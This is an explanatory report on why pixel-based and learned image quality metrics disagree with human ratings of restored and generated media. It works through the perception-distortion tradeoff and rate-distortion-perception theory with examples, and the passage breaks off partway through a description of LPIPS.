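# Why reference metrics and human judgement disagree about generated images, audio and video

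## What reference metrics measure and what people are asked to judge

Image quality assessment is the branch of engineering that tries to measure how good a picture looks, and audio and video have their own versions. Researchers who build systems that generate or restore images, sound and video need these measurements to tell whether a new system beats the old one. They can compute a score, often for how closely the output matches a recorded original, or they can ask people to judge the output. Most published comparisons rely on scores because they are cheap and anyone can reproduce them, while asking people is slow and expensive. But the two methods often rank the same systems differently.

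Super-resolution, the task of producing a larger, more detailed image from a small one, is a clear example. Su, Rocafort and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Perception Gap in Image Super-Resolution Evaluation*, ran seven super-resolution models on 312 test images and showed people the results two at a time. In one example, a picture of a lemon, the model Real-ESRGAN left parts of the peel blurred, while the model SeeSR filled them with texture. The textured lemon looks better to a human eye, but the blurred one scored higher on SSIM, a standard formula for similarity to the original photograph.

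The disagreement over the lemon also appears across DIV2K, one of the study's test sets. Ranking the models by SSIM partly reversed the viewers' order, with a rank correlation of -0.348, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and -1 means the reverse order. For PSNR, an older and even more common formula, the correlation was -0.079, which is close to no relation. The model with the highest SSIM was the viewers' favourite 5% of the time, compared with about 14% expected from picking one of the seven models at random.

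Researchers rely heavily on these formulas. In *Evaluation of Visual Processing Should Be Human-Centered, Not Metric-Centered*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 26 image restoration models published between 2014 and 2025. They found PSNR reported for 96.2% of the models and a user study for 19.2%. The disagreement between metrics and human judgement comes partly from what the formulas compute and partly from what researchers ask people to judge.

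### Tasks with one original and tasks with many answers

Super-resolution researchers usually make their own test inputs from sharp photographs. They shrink a photograph, give the small version to the model and compare the result with the original, which is called the reference or ground truth. Denoising works the same way, except that researchers add noise instead of shrinking the image. In compression, the reference is the file before encoding. In speech enhancement, it is typically a clean recording, which researchers mix with background noise to make the model's input.

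Other tasks have no such original. If someone asks a text-to-image model for a dog on a beach, thousands of different pictures would satisfy the request. The same is true of music or video made from a written description. Researchers can collect real photographs of dogs on beaches, but comparing a generated picture with one of them pixel by pixel would tell them almost nothing.

The distinction between the two kinds of task is less sharp than it looks. Shrinking a picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 128 by 128 leaves one pixel for every sixteen, so many different large pictures shrink to the same small one. The model can't tell from the small picture which of them was the recorded original, but a score computed against the original treats it as the only right answer.

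### Three classes of metric

A full-reference metric is a score computed by comparing an output with its own reference. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS are full-reference metrics for images, and PESQ is one for speech. LPIPS compares features from a neural network instead of raw pixels. These metrics can be used only for tasks that have a reference.

A no-reference metric is a score computed from the output alone. Kukuzei, Borisov and colleagues (2026), in *DISRQAD*, a large study of super-resolution scores, point out that such metrics differ in where their idea of quality comes from. NIQE rests on the statistics of natural scenes and uses no human scores, while MUSIQ is a network trained on people's ratings. DNSMOS does a similar job for speech. A no-reference metric can be applied to anything, including a photograph whose original nobody has. The price is that it cannot register whether a detail is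 true. A crisp window that was never in the building may raise the score as much as a real one. (Between these two classes sit reduced-reference metrics, which use a few features of the original instead of the whole of it. They play little part in what follows.)

A distribution metric compares a set of outputs with a set of real examples. The best known is FID, which summarises each set using statistics of neural network features and measures the distance between the summaries, so it does not score individual images.

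These classes of metric can disagree with one another, even before they are compared with human judgement. In *FDIR*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) restored heavily compressed JPEG photographs with several methods. On 100 DIV2K photographs saved at JPEG quality 5, FBCNN, a regression-based model (one trained to minimise average error), had a better PSNR than the diffusion-based model CODiff, at 26.24 decibels against 24.50 (higher is better). CODiff had the better FID, at 33.0 against 44.7 (lower is better). If a paper reported only one of these metrics, its choice of metric would determine which model appeared better. Chen and colleagues collected no ratings, so we can't tell from these results which set of pictures people would have chosen.

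### What PSNR and SSIM compute

Both formulas treat an image as a list of numbers. In an ordinary 8-bit greyscale image each pixel has a value from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Let $x_i$ be the value of pixel $i$ in the reference, $y_i$ the value of the same pixel in the output, and $N$ the number of pixels. The mean squared error is

$$\mathrm{MSE}(x,y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-y_i)^2$$

The difference $x_i-y_i$ is the error at one pixel. Squaring removes its sign and makes large errors count disproportionately: one pixel that is off by 20 adds as much as four pixels that are off by 10. The peak signal-to-noise ratio puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale:

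$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{L^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

Here $L$ is the largest possible pixel value, 255 in this case. A higher PSNR means less error. Halving the mean squared error adds about 3 decibels to the PSNR, and cutting it to a tenth adds 10. Wang and Bovik (2009) note in *Mean Squared Error* that, for images with the same range of values, PSNR gives no information beyond the mean squared error.

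Wang and Bovik also explain why engineers have used the measure for more than fifty years. It takes little computation, it has a physical meaning (the energy of the error), and it is smooth and so easy to minimise. It is also a convention, so anyone comparing a new method with old ones has to report it. But they point out that anyone who uses the formula also accepts its assumptions, usually without noticing. One is that the order of the pixels makes no difference, so scrambling the reference and the output in the same way leaves the score unchanged. Another is that the sign of the error makes no difference. In one of their demonstrations, adding a constant to every pixel of a picture brightens it slightly, and adding the same constant with a random sign at each pixel covers it in noise, but the mean squared error is 400 in both cases.

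SSIM, the structural similarity index, was meant to repair this. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, started from the idea that human vision is adapted to picking out structure, so that a picture loses quality when its structure changes and much less when it merely gets brighter. Their formula compares a small patch $x$ of the reference with the patch $y$ at the same place in the output:

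$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{xy}+C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_3}$$

The first fraction compares brightness. It equals 1 when the average pixel values of the two patches, $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$, match. It responds to relative differences, roughly as the eye does. A change from 10 to 20 lowers it to about 0.80, while a change from 200 to 210 lowers it only to 0.999. The second fraction compares contrast in the same way, using the standard deviations $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$, which measure how widely the pixel values spread. Blurring a textured patch reduces that spread and so lowers this term.

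The third fraction compares structure. $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance of the two patches, and apart from the constant, the fraction is their correlation coefficient. It approaches 1 when light and dark fall in the same places in both patches, 0 when the patches are unrelated, and -1 when one patch is light exactly where the other is dark. The small constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ keep the fractions stable when a patch is nearly black or nearly flat. To score a whole image, a program slides a window of 11 by 11 pixels across it and averages the results.

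In the brightening demonstration SSIM does what its designers wanted. The evenly brightened picture gets 0.982 and the noisy one 0.403.

But SSIM still compares each place in the output with the same place in the reference, and this is a serious restriction. If the reference consists of vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately black (0) and white (255), and the output is the same pattern shifted sideways by one pixel, anyone close enough to see the stripes will see the same stripes in both. But every black pixel has become white and every white pixel black, so each error is 255, the mean squared error is $255^2$ and the PSNR is $10\log_{10}1$, or 0 decibels, the lowest possible score for an 8-bit image. A plain grey rectangle with the value 127.5 everywhere scores higher, at about 6 decibels, because each error is half as large and the mean squared error is a quarter as large.

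| Compared with the original stripes | MSE | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same stripes, shifted by one pixel | 65,025 | 0 dB | -0.996 |
| Uniform mid-grey | 16,256 | 6.0 dB | 0.004 |

SSIM also scores the stripes below the grey rectangle. The stripes match the original's brightness and contrast perfectly, but their structure term falls almost to -1 because light and dark have changed places. The grey rectangle loses nearly all of its score on the contrast term and ends up just above zero.

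Real photographs show the same effect as one-pixel stripes, but less dramatically. Wang and Bovik altered a portrait of Einstein in several ways. A small shift to the right, which barely affects perceived quality, produced a mean squared error of 871 and an SSIM of 0.404. A visible blur produced 308 and 0.641. The blurred portrait therefore scores better than the shifted one on both metrics, and the gap in PSNR is about 4.5 decibels. Wang and Bovik call this sensitivity to shifts a drawback of basic SSIM and describe a variant, CW-SSIM, that tolerates small displacements. The shifted portrait scores 0.933 on CW-SSIM and the blurred one 0.603.

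### Turning opinions into numbers

Researchers collect human judgements in two main forms. For a mean opinion score (MOS), each person rates one item at a time, usually on a five-point scale, and the researchers average the ratings. Kukuzei and colleagues used the categories "very poor", "poor", "satisfactory", "good" and "excellent", with at least 13 ratings for each of 14,000 images. In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two versions and picks the better one. This is easier for untrained people because they don't have to decide what "satisfactory" means, but the number of pairs grows quickly as versions are added. Su and colleagues compared eight versions of each picture (seven outputs and the original), which makes 28 possible pairs. A statistical model then converts the choices into a scale, where a more lopsided vote between two versions puts them further apart.

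To validate a metric, researchers compute it on images that people have already judged and check whether the two agree. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation (SRCC). Rank $n$ outputs by human judgement, rank them again by the metric, and let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of output $i$. If there are no ties,

$$\mathrm{SRCC}=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If a metric swaps the best two of four outputs and ranks the others correctly, the squared rank differences add up to 2 and Spearman's rank correlation is 0.8. This correlation depends only on order, so it can compare decibels with opinion scores even though they have no common unit. Pairwise accuracy is a simpler alternative. It is the share of pairs in which the metric gives the higher score to the version that people chose. In the example, it is five pairs out of six, or 83%. Random guessing would get 50%,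 so an accuracy of 60% is only 10 percentage points better than chance.

A metric's validation covers only the kinds of images it was tested on. In 2004 Wang and colleagues tested SSIM on 344 compressed versions of 29 photographs, and it agreed with the ratings better than PSNR and the other metrics they tried, on every criterion they used. SSIM also does well on older super-resolution outputs. On the QADS dataset, Su and colleagues measured an average rank correlation of 0.927 for SSIM and 0.727 for PSNR. The same formulas gave negative correlations on DIV2K because they were scoring the outputs of different models. Kukuzei and colleagues found a similar drop within a single study, where the rank correlation between PSNR and opinion scores was 0.630 for outputs of non-diffusion models and 0.257 for outputs of diffusion models.

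The correlation between PSNR and human ratings is weakly positive in one study and slightly negative in another. The choice of images and models matters, but some of the gap probably comes from how the correlation was calculated. Su and colleagues computed it separately for each picture and then averaged, so their figure describes how well PSNR ranks different versions of the same scene. Kukuzei and colleagues pooled all the diffusion outputs, across scenes and kinds of damage to the input. Pooling can make a metric look better, because a badly damaged input tends to produce an output with both a low score and a low rating, whichever model is used. Su and colleagues computed the correlation both ways on four further datasets. On SRIQA-Bench, the only one of the four with outputs of diffusion models, the rank correlation of PSNR was -0.346 within pictures and 0.078 across the pool. On the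 other three, pooling lowered the correlation, for example from 0.727 to 0.562 on QADS. The within-picture figure is the more relevant one for choosing between models for the same job.

### Realism, preference and fidelity

"Human judgement", which this report has so far treated as a single thing, can refer to at least three. Realism is whether an output could pass for a real photograph or recording, preference is which of several outputs a person would rather have, and fidelity is whether the output shows what was actually there. If a blurry photograph of a car were restored so that the number plate looked sharp and natural but had one wrong digit, it would do well on realism and probably on preference. It would fail on fidelity, and the police couldn't use the plate to identify the car. Realism and preference can also differ, since many people prefer a portrait in which the skin is smoother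 than real skin.

Wang and colleagues warned in 2004 that an observer will score the same image differently under different instructions. What the observer can see matters at least as much. The raters in the study by Kukuzei and colleagues saw each output alone, without the small input or the original, so they could judge how good it looked but not whether it was true to the scene. Kukuzei and colleagues say that an attractive image that contradicts the scene may get a high score. The viewers in the study by Su and colleagues gave a preference: they saw two versions of the same content and picked the one with better perceptual quality.

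Preferences also depend on the subject of the picture. Yu and colleagues compared SUPIR, a diffusion-based model, with HAT, which is built to keep pixel error low. Overall, people judged SUPIR at least as good in 83.5% of cases, but for hand-drawn pictures they judged HAT at least as good in 77.7%. An average preference therefore depends on the mix of test images as well as on the two models.

Some studies show people the original so that they can judge fidelity too. In *Super-Resolution in The Right Latent Space*, a 2026 paper on restoration, participants saw the damaged input and the original above two restorations. They had to weigh, in one answer, whether each restoration matched the real scene and whether it looked sharp and natural, so a vote does not reveal which of the two decided it. *Recovering What Matters, Transferring Only What Is Reliable* (2026) describes a study that asked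 about preference and fidelity separately. For preference, people saw the low-quality input and a guide image from which the model could borrow detail. For fidelity, they saw the true original and picked the result that matched it more closely. The new model won 84.2% of the preference votes and 89.3% of the fidelity votes, where 50% would mean no difference from its rivals. A model can therefore do well on both questions without giving up one to gain the other.

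PSNR can disagree with people even when they are asked to judge fidelity, so the disagreement can't be explained only by people judging realism instead. *VHA* (2026) asked 200 participants to compare originals with the outputs of six generative super-resolution models and judge how much invented content each output contained. PSNR correlated with their answers at no more than 0.18, and SSIM at about 0.01. All six models were generative, so these figures may not carry over to comparisons with older, blurrier methods. The correlation may be weak because the errors that lower PSNR most are not always the ones people consider invented. A wrong letter on a shop sign changes only a few pixels and barely lowers PSNR, while a lawn with every blade of grass slightly out of place lowers it far more, even though hardly anyone would call the lawn invented.

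## Why the output with the lowest error looks blurred

A model can avoid the heavy penalty for misplaced blades of grass by drawing no separate blades. A smooth green surface is wrong at nearly every pixel, but only slightly. A little algebra shows that this is the best a model can do when the score is squared error.

### Averaging the possible originals

Let $X$ be the value of one pixel in the original, $Y$ the damaged input and $c$ the value that the model outputs. The input usually leaves several values of $X$ possible, some more probable than others. For a given input $y$, the expected squared error is

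$$\mathbb{E}[(X-c)^2\mid Y=y]=\mathrm{Var}(X\mid Y=y)+\big(\mathbb{E}[X\mid Y=y]-c\big)^2$$

The variance measures how uncertain the pixel's value is given the input, and it does not depend on $c$. The other term is zero when $c$ equals the average of the possible values, weighted by their probability given the input. The same holds at every pixel, so the image with the least expected error is the pixel-by-pixel weighted average of all the originals that could have produced the input. Statisticians call this average the posterior mean.

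Suppose that shrinking has turned the one-pixel stripes into plain grey, so you can't tell from the input whether the original pattern began with black or white. A model that draws stripes will get every pixel wrong half the time and match the original otherwise, for an average squared error of about 32,500. A model that outputs grey will always have an error of about 16,250, half as much, even though the original was certainly not grey.

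The same thing happens with photographs. If the edge of a roof could lie at any of five neighbouring positions, the average of the five pictures has a soft ramp where each picture has a sharp edge. Fine texture mostly cancels out, leaving what the candidates share, such as broad shapes and colours. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, showed this with pictures made of 100 small black-and-white images, mostly handwritten digits. They added noise and computed the posterior mean from the known set of possible digits. The results were blurry and unlike anything in the set.

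### Why the most probable original fails too

Outputting the single most probable original instead of an average also fails, even though that original is a valid image. Blau and Michaeli show why with a small example. The original $X$ can only be -1, 0 or 1, and the input is $Y=X+N$, where $N$ is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Let the probabilities of the three values be 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

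If the input is 1, the posterior probabilities of -1, 0 and 1 are about 0.09, 0.21 and 0.70. The posterior mean is therefore about 0.60, a value that $X$ never takes. The most probable value is 1, which $X$ can take. But a model that always picks the most probable value will never output 0, although 0 is the right answer a fifth of the time. The strongest evidence for an original of 0 is an input of exactly 0. Even then, 0 has a weight of only 0.2, its prior probability, while 1 and -1 each have a weight of $0.4\times e^{-1/2}$, or about 0.243. Any other input makes 1 or -1 even more probable relative to 0. The model never outputs 0 whenever the natural logarithm of the ratio of the prior probability of 1 (or -1) to that of 0, here 0.4/0.2, exceeds 1/2.

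Although each output is now valid, the outputs as a group are wrong. The digit experiment used a set of 54,000 digits and 5,400 identical blank images, so a blank was 5,400 times as probable as any particular digit. As Blau and Michaeli raised the noise, blanks filled more of the restored picture. *What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) gives a simpler example. If a coin lands heads slightly more than half the time, the most probable long sequence of tosses is all heads, but anyone who saw that sequence would suspect a fault.

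### The perception-distortion function

Blau and Michaeli turned these examples into a general theory. An original $X$ comes from the distribution $p_X$ of natural images, some process degrades it into $Y$, and a model produces an output $\hat X$ from $Y$, possibly with some randomness. The distortion is the average $\mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)]$, where $\Delta$ can be any full-reference measure of dissimilarity. They measure perceptual quality by the divergence $d(p_X,p_{\hat X})$ between the distribution of natural images and the distribution of the model's outputs. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so a lower value means better perceptual quality.

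The choice of a divergence comes from a common type of experiment, in which people see an image and guess whether it is real or a model's output. If both are equally likely, the best possible observer succeeds with probability

$$p_{\text{success}}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}(p_X,p_{\hat X})$$

Here $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, which for a finite set of items is half the sum of the absolute differences between each item's two probabilities. In the three-value example, always choosing the most probable value gives -1 and 1 half the time each. The distance from the true probabilities is $\tfrac12(0.1+0.2+0.1)=0.2$, so the best observer is right 60% of the time. The posterior mean is almost never exactly -1, 0 or 1, so the best observer can identify its outputs every time.

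The perception-distortion function is the best perceptual quality that any model can reach with a distortion of at most $D$:

$$P(D)=\min_{p_{\hat X\mid Y}} d(p_X,p_{\hat X})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)]\le D$$

Blau and Michaeli proved that $P(D)$ never increases as $D$ grows, and that it is convex if the divergence is convex in its second argument. It never increases because a looser limit on distortion adds models to choose from and removes none, so the best of them can't be worse. To show convexity, suppose a coin toss for each input decides which of two models on the curve to use. The distortion is the average of their distortions, and the outputs follow a mixture of their two distributions. With a convex divergence, the mixture is no further from natural images than the two models' outputs are on average. The curve therefore can't rise above the straight line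 between any two of its points.

Because the curve is convex, it is steepest where distortion is lowest. If a model's error is already very low, reducing it slightly further makes the output much less realistic. At the other end of the curve, the last small gain in realism requires a large increase in distortion.

The theorem needs few assumptions. The damage must destroy information, because otherwise a model could recover the original exactly and score perfectly on both counts. The model must also work from the input alone. A guide image counts as part of the input and changes the curve, which is one reason why the model in *Recovering What Matters, Transferring Only What Is Reliable* could win the votes on both preference and fidelity. A model can also improve on both if it is far from the curve, where improving one doesn't require worsening the other. The convexity condition on the divergence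 is mild. Total variation meets it, as does the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another common measure of how far apart two distributions are. Without this condition the curve may not be convex, but it still never increases.

### What a better distortion measure can change

The theorem covers PSNR, SSIM and distances between neural network features because it assumes almost nothing about $\Delta$. But a curve that never increases could still be flat, and then lowering distortion would not reduce realism. This can happen for particular tasks. If the value 0 never occurred in the three-value example, choosing the more probable of -1 and 1 would produce each half the time, which is the right distribution.

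Blau and Michaeli proved that such a match is fragile if the distortion measure has a single best model. The best output for a given input depends only on which originals could have produced that input, not on how common the input is. If the mix of inputs changes, the distribution of originals changes with it. The outputs can still match the originals after every such change only if, for each input, they vary in the same way as the possible originals do. Such a model chooses at random among the possible originals. It can have the lowest distortion only if the outputs it chooses among are equally good, but then the best model is not unique, which contradicts the starting assumption. When several models tie for lowest distortion, at least one of them has the wrong distribution, so minimising the measure still does not guarantee realism.

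A better measure can make the conflict milder, though. If a measure checked only whether the output shows the right digit, a model could pick the most probable digit and draw it in any realistic handwriting without raising its error, and blurring the digit would not lower the error. Some conflict would remain, because a model that always picks the most probable digit may produce too many ones and too few sevens.

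Blau and Michaeli looked for the same pattern in 16 super-resolution models, using NIQE for perceptual quality and six full-reference metrics for distortion. With every metric, no model combined the lowest distortion with the best perceptual quality, and among the models that came closest, distortion rose as perceptual quality improved. The conflict tended to be weaker for metrics that capture the content of images better. Results from 16 models can't prove that the combination is impossible, and NIQE is only a substitute for human judgement. But the theory helps explain why SSIM agreed with people on the older outputs in QADS and disagreed on DIV2K, since models can improve on both measures until they get close to the curve, where one improves at the expense of the other.

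### The price of perfect perceptual quality

Blau and Michaeli also limit how much squared error realism has to add. Let $D_{\min}$ be the error of the posterior mean. A model can have exactly the right output distribution with an error of at most $2D_{\min}$, which is a loss of about 3 decibels of PSNR. Posterior sampling, which picks one of the possible originals at random according to its posterior probability, has an error of $2D_{\min}$. For a given input, the true original and the sample are independent draws from the same distribution, so their expected squared difference is twice the variance of that distribution, and this variance is the error of the posterior mean.

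The guessed stripes have exactly twice the squared error of the grey rectangle. Among the 16 super-resolution models, those with the best perceptual quality had a root mean squared error nearly $\sqrt2$ times the lowest, or nearly twice the squared error. FBCNN's lead of 1.74 decibels over CODiff on compressed photographs is also within the factor-of-two limit, although that limit strictly applies to ideal models, and neither of these is ideal.

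Often the cost can be lower. Suppose $X$ and the noise $N$ both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and $Y=X+N$. The posterior mean is $Y/2$. More generally, the error of an output $aY$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[(X-aY)^2]=1-2a+2a^2$$

The error is smallest at $a=1/2$, where it equals 0.5. But $Y$ has variance 2, so $Y/2$ has variance 0.5 and its values lie too close to zero. About 4.6% of the originals have an absolute value above 2, compared with 0.5% of the outputs. The outputs are accurate on average but contain too few extreme values, which is the one-dimensional counterpart of blur.

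Multiplying $Y$ by a larger number than 1/2 is enough to restore the right variance. With $a=1/\sqrt2$, the outputs have variance 1, the same as the originals, and the error is $2-\sqrt2$, or about 0.586. Posterior sampling, which adds fresh noise to $Y/2$, also gets the distribution right, but its error is 1.0.

| Output | Variance of outputs | Mean squared error | Loss against the best, in dB |
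|---|---|---|---|
| $Y/2$ (posterior mean) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $Y/\sqrt2$ | 1 | 0.586 | 0.7 |
| Posterior sample | 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Random draw that ignores the input | 1 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found a formula for the whole curve when the distortion is squared error and the divergence is the Wasserstein-2 distance. This distance measures how far one has to move the values of one distribution, in root mean square, to turn it into the other by the cheapest route. Let $D^*$ be the error of the posterior mean and $P^*$ its distance from the distribution of the originals. The least error at perceptual distance $P$ is then

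$$D(P)=D^*+(P^*-P)^2\quad\text{for } P\le P^*$$

For two normal distributions with the same mean, the Wasserstein-2 distance is the difference between their standard deviations. In the example, $P^*=1-0.707=0.293$, so $D(0)=0.5+0.293^2=0.586$, as before. The error rises faster as the perceptual gap closes. Removing the first half of the gap raises the error from 0.5 to 0.521, and removing the second half raises it to 0.586, an increase three times as large.

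The quadratic formula holds for any distribution of images, but other choices of distortion and divergence give curves of other shapes. For example, Freirich, Weinberger and Meir (2024) proved in *Characterization of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Finite Channels with Arbitrary Metrics* that the curve consists of straight segments when there are finitely many possible values and the divergence is the related Wasserstein-1 distance.

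Posterior sampling therefore often produces more error than realism requires. Freirich and colleagues show that it is the best way to get a perfect distribution when the input reveals some parts of the signal completely and nothing about the rest. The stripes are such a case, because the grey input contains no clue about where the pattern starts. Most real inputs contain partial clues about most details, so a model could be just as realistic with less error.

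### Moving along the curve

Medical imaging may call for low error and holiday photographs for a sharp look, so researchers have looked for ways to choose a point on the curve. One method is to train a GAN-based model with the loss

$$\ell=\ell_{\text{distortion}}+\lambda\,\ell_{\text{adv}}$$

The adversarial term $\ell_{\text{adv}}$ measures how well a second network, the discriminator, can tell the outputs from real images, and it approximates the divergence between their distributions. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much realism counts. Blau and Michaeli trained denoisers for the handwritten digits with values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.3, and as $\lambda$ increased, the outputs gradually became sharper but less accurate. One denoiser had the same error as the most-probable-original method but far better perceptual quality. The drawback is that each value of $\lambda$ requires retraining.

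Freirich and colleagues proved that, in their setting, weighted averages of two models' outputs can reach every point on the tradeoff between error and realism. One model must have the least error overall, and the other must have the least error among models whose outputs match the distribution of real images. They tried this with two existing super-resolution models, EDSR for low error and ESRGAN for realism. One blend had almost the same root mean squared error as a version of a third model, SRGAN (18.15 against 18.09), and the statistics of its small patches were closer to those of real photographs.

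More recent methods need only one model. *Traversing Distortion-Perception Tradeoff using a Single Score-Based Generative Model* (2025) uses a diffusion-based model, and *Flow Map Denoisers* (Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra, 2026) uses a flow map. A flow model gradually turns noise into an image, using a network that gives the direction and speed of change at each time from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished image). A noisy photograph corresponds to some time $s$ in between. If a program follows the direction given at time $s$ in a straight line to time 1, it arrives at the posterior mean, but if it keeps updating the direction along the way, it arrives at a realistic image.

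A flow map predicts the average direction between $s$ and a later time $t$. The denoiser follows this average in a straight line to the end:

$$D_{s,t}(x)=x+(1-s)\,v(x,s,t)$$

Setting $t=s$ gives the posterior mean, and $t=1$ gives a realistic output. In the Gaussian example, $s=0.5$ and the two settings produce $Y/2$ and $Y/\sqrt2$. At $t=0.75$ the output is about $0.618\,Y$, with an error of 0.528, which again lies exactly on Freirich and colleagues' curve. Zilberstein and colleagues proved that this works for normal distributions with the same variance in every direction. For photographs of faces they have only experimental evidence, in which raising $t$ increased the error but improved the FID.

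### Compression adds bit rate

In restoration the damage is given, but the designer of a compression system also decides what to throw away. The number of bits becomes a third quantity. Matsumoto (2018), in *Introducing the Perception-Distortion Tradeoff into the Rate-Distortion Theory of General Information Sources*, analysed all three together, and Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, studied the function

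$$R(D,P)=\min_{p_{\hat X\mid X}} I(X;\hat X)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)]\le D,\quad d(p_X,p_{\hat X})\le P$$

The mutual information $I(X;\hat X)$ is the number of bits that the output carries about the original. Without the limit on $P$, the definition reduces to Claude Shannon's rate-distortion function. Blau and Michaeli showed that requiring high perceptual quality generally raises the rate-distortion curve, so a designer has to use more bits or accept more distortion.

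Realism alone requires no bits. Hamdi and Gündüz (2026) point out in *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination* that a decoder could ignore the file and show a random picture from a fixed database. Bits are needed to make the picture resemble the original. When bits are scarce, a system that minimises squared error uses none on fine detail whose loss adds little to the error. Hamdi and Gündüz give this as the reason JPEG photographs look blurred at low bit rates.

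In the Gaussian case, the least possible squared error with half a bit for each value of $X$ is 0.5. If the outputs must also have the right distribution, the designer can keep the error at 0.5 by using about 0.6 bits, or stay at half a bit and accept an error of 0.586. These figures assume that the encoder and decoder share a long list of random numbers in advance. Without any randomness, a file of $k$ bits can produce at most $2^k$ different outputs, too few to match the variety of the originals. The decoder can add random detail of its own, but Salehkalaibar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff Based on the Conditional-Distribution Perception Measure*, found that matching the distribution perfectly then exactly doubles the least possible squared error at the same bit rate. In the Gaussian case that gives an error of 1.0, the same as for posterior sampling.

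An experiment in *Fast Training-free Perceptual Image Compression* (2025) fits the factor of two. The method changes only the decoder of an existing compression system. On photographs of bedrooms, PSNR and FID fell together as a noise setting increased, and FID began to level off once PSNR had dropped by about 3 decibels, which corresponds to a doubling of mean squared error. The experiment used FID to measure realism, so it doesn't show when people would have stopped seeing an improvement.

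### Matching a distribution and satisfying a viewer

All these results depend on defining perceptual quality as closeness between two distributions. *A Synonymous Variational Perspective on the Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2026) notes that researchers adopted this definition as a modelling assumption rather than deriving it from first principles. It is also an odd description of what a viewer does, because a distribution is a property of a collection of images, while a person usually looks at one image and decides whether it seems real.

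*The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz, 2025) gives the example of a system that picks its pictures from a very large but fixed set of real photographs. The divergence from the distribution of all natural images may be large, but no viewer would notice anything wrong. Theis similarly compares a divergence to an observer who has seen infinitely many examples, and a no-reference metric to one who remembers none. People are somewhere in between. In a rating session, they would soon notice if a model produced the same beautiful picture every time, but a no-reference metric would keep giving that picture the same high score.

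Theis proposes a measure that works on single images or small batches:

$$U(x)=-\log P(x)-K(x)$$

The first term is the number of bits that an ideal code for real images would use for $x$, and $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs $x$. An image is suspicious if this program is much shorter than the encoded image. An ideal code for fair coin flips would use 1,000 bits for a thousand heads in a row, but a very short program can print them, so $U$ is high. No program can compute $K$ for every input, which makes $U$ a theoretical standard more than a usable metric.

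Hamdi and colleagues used this idea to test whether the conflict depends on judging whole collections, and found that it doesn't, at least in their mathematical model. When they required each output to pass every computable test of realism on its own, the lowest bit rate for a given distortion was the same as when the distributions had to match perfectly. This is because the statistics can be measured from one long output. In the Gaussian example, a single list of a thousand values of $Y/2$ would have a variance near 0.5, which would be enough to show that something was wrong. Judging each output on its own did remove the need for shared random numbers, which may explain why designers of neural compression systems have not reported needing them. The proof applies to very long sequences of independent symbols, but the pixels of a photograph depend heavily on one another, so the result supports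 the theory for images without proving it.

Because human vision is limited, realism could still require less added error than the theory predicts. A viewer who can't detect small deviations doesn't need $P=0$, and closing the last part of the gap adds the most error. If people in the Gaussian example failed to notice half of the original gap, an output with an error of 0.521 would look as good to them as one with an error of 0.586. How much deviation people tolerate in real images is an empirical question, and Blau and Michaeli leave open which divergence best matches human perception.

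The definition also doesn't depend on whether each output matches its input. If a model restored half of all blurred cats as dogs and an equal number of blurred dogs as cats, its outputs could together match the real distribution perfectly. The distortion measure would have to detect the mistake. A realistic detail that the scene never contained counts as a hallucination, however well it fits the real distribution.

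Taste is harder for the theory to explain, because people do not always want the most typical result. Some real photographs are badly lit or slightly out of focus, and a model that matched their distribution exactly would have to reproduce those faults at the usual rate. A model that avoided them would have a worse perceptual score in the theory but would probably get more votes from viewers. The choice of distribution also matters because, as Theis points out, an image is realistic only relative to a particular source. A handwritten digit can be a realistic digit without being a realistic photograph. This may be part of the reason viewers in the study by Yu and colleagues turned against SUPIR on hand-drawn pictures, because texture that suits a photograph can look wrong in a drawing. The theorem explains why the output with the least error looks unreal, but it can't predict which of two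 realistic outputs a person will prefer.

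## Comparing learned features instead of pixels

The conflict between low error and realism is milder if the distortion measure ignores differences that viewers don't notice or mind. PSNR and SSIM ignore very few of them. Since 2018, the usual solution has been to run both images through a neural network and compare its internal responses instead of the pixels. LPIPS and DISTS, the best-known metrics of this kind, matched human judgements better than PSNR did in most of the early tests, but they have lost much of that advantage on the outputs of diffusion-based models.

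### How LPIPS computes a distance

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, built LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) on networks that other researchers had trained to name the objects in photographs, such as AlexNet and VGG. Each layer of such a network slides a set of small filters over its input, and each filter produces a grid of numbers known as a feature map, or channel. A high number in an early layer might mark an edge at a certain angle, while in a later layer it might mark fur or lettering. To compare an output $x_0$ with its reference $x$, a program takes four steps:

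1. It runs both images through the same network and keeps the feature maps of several layers. Each position in a layer now has a vector, with one number per channel.
2. It divides every vector by its own length, so that all vectors have length 1.
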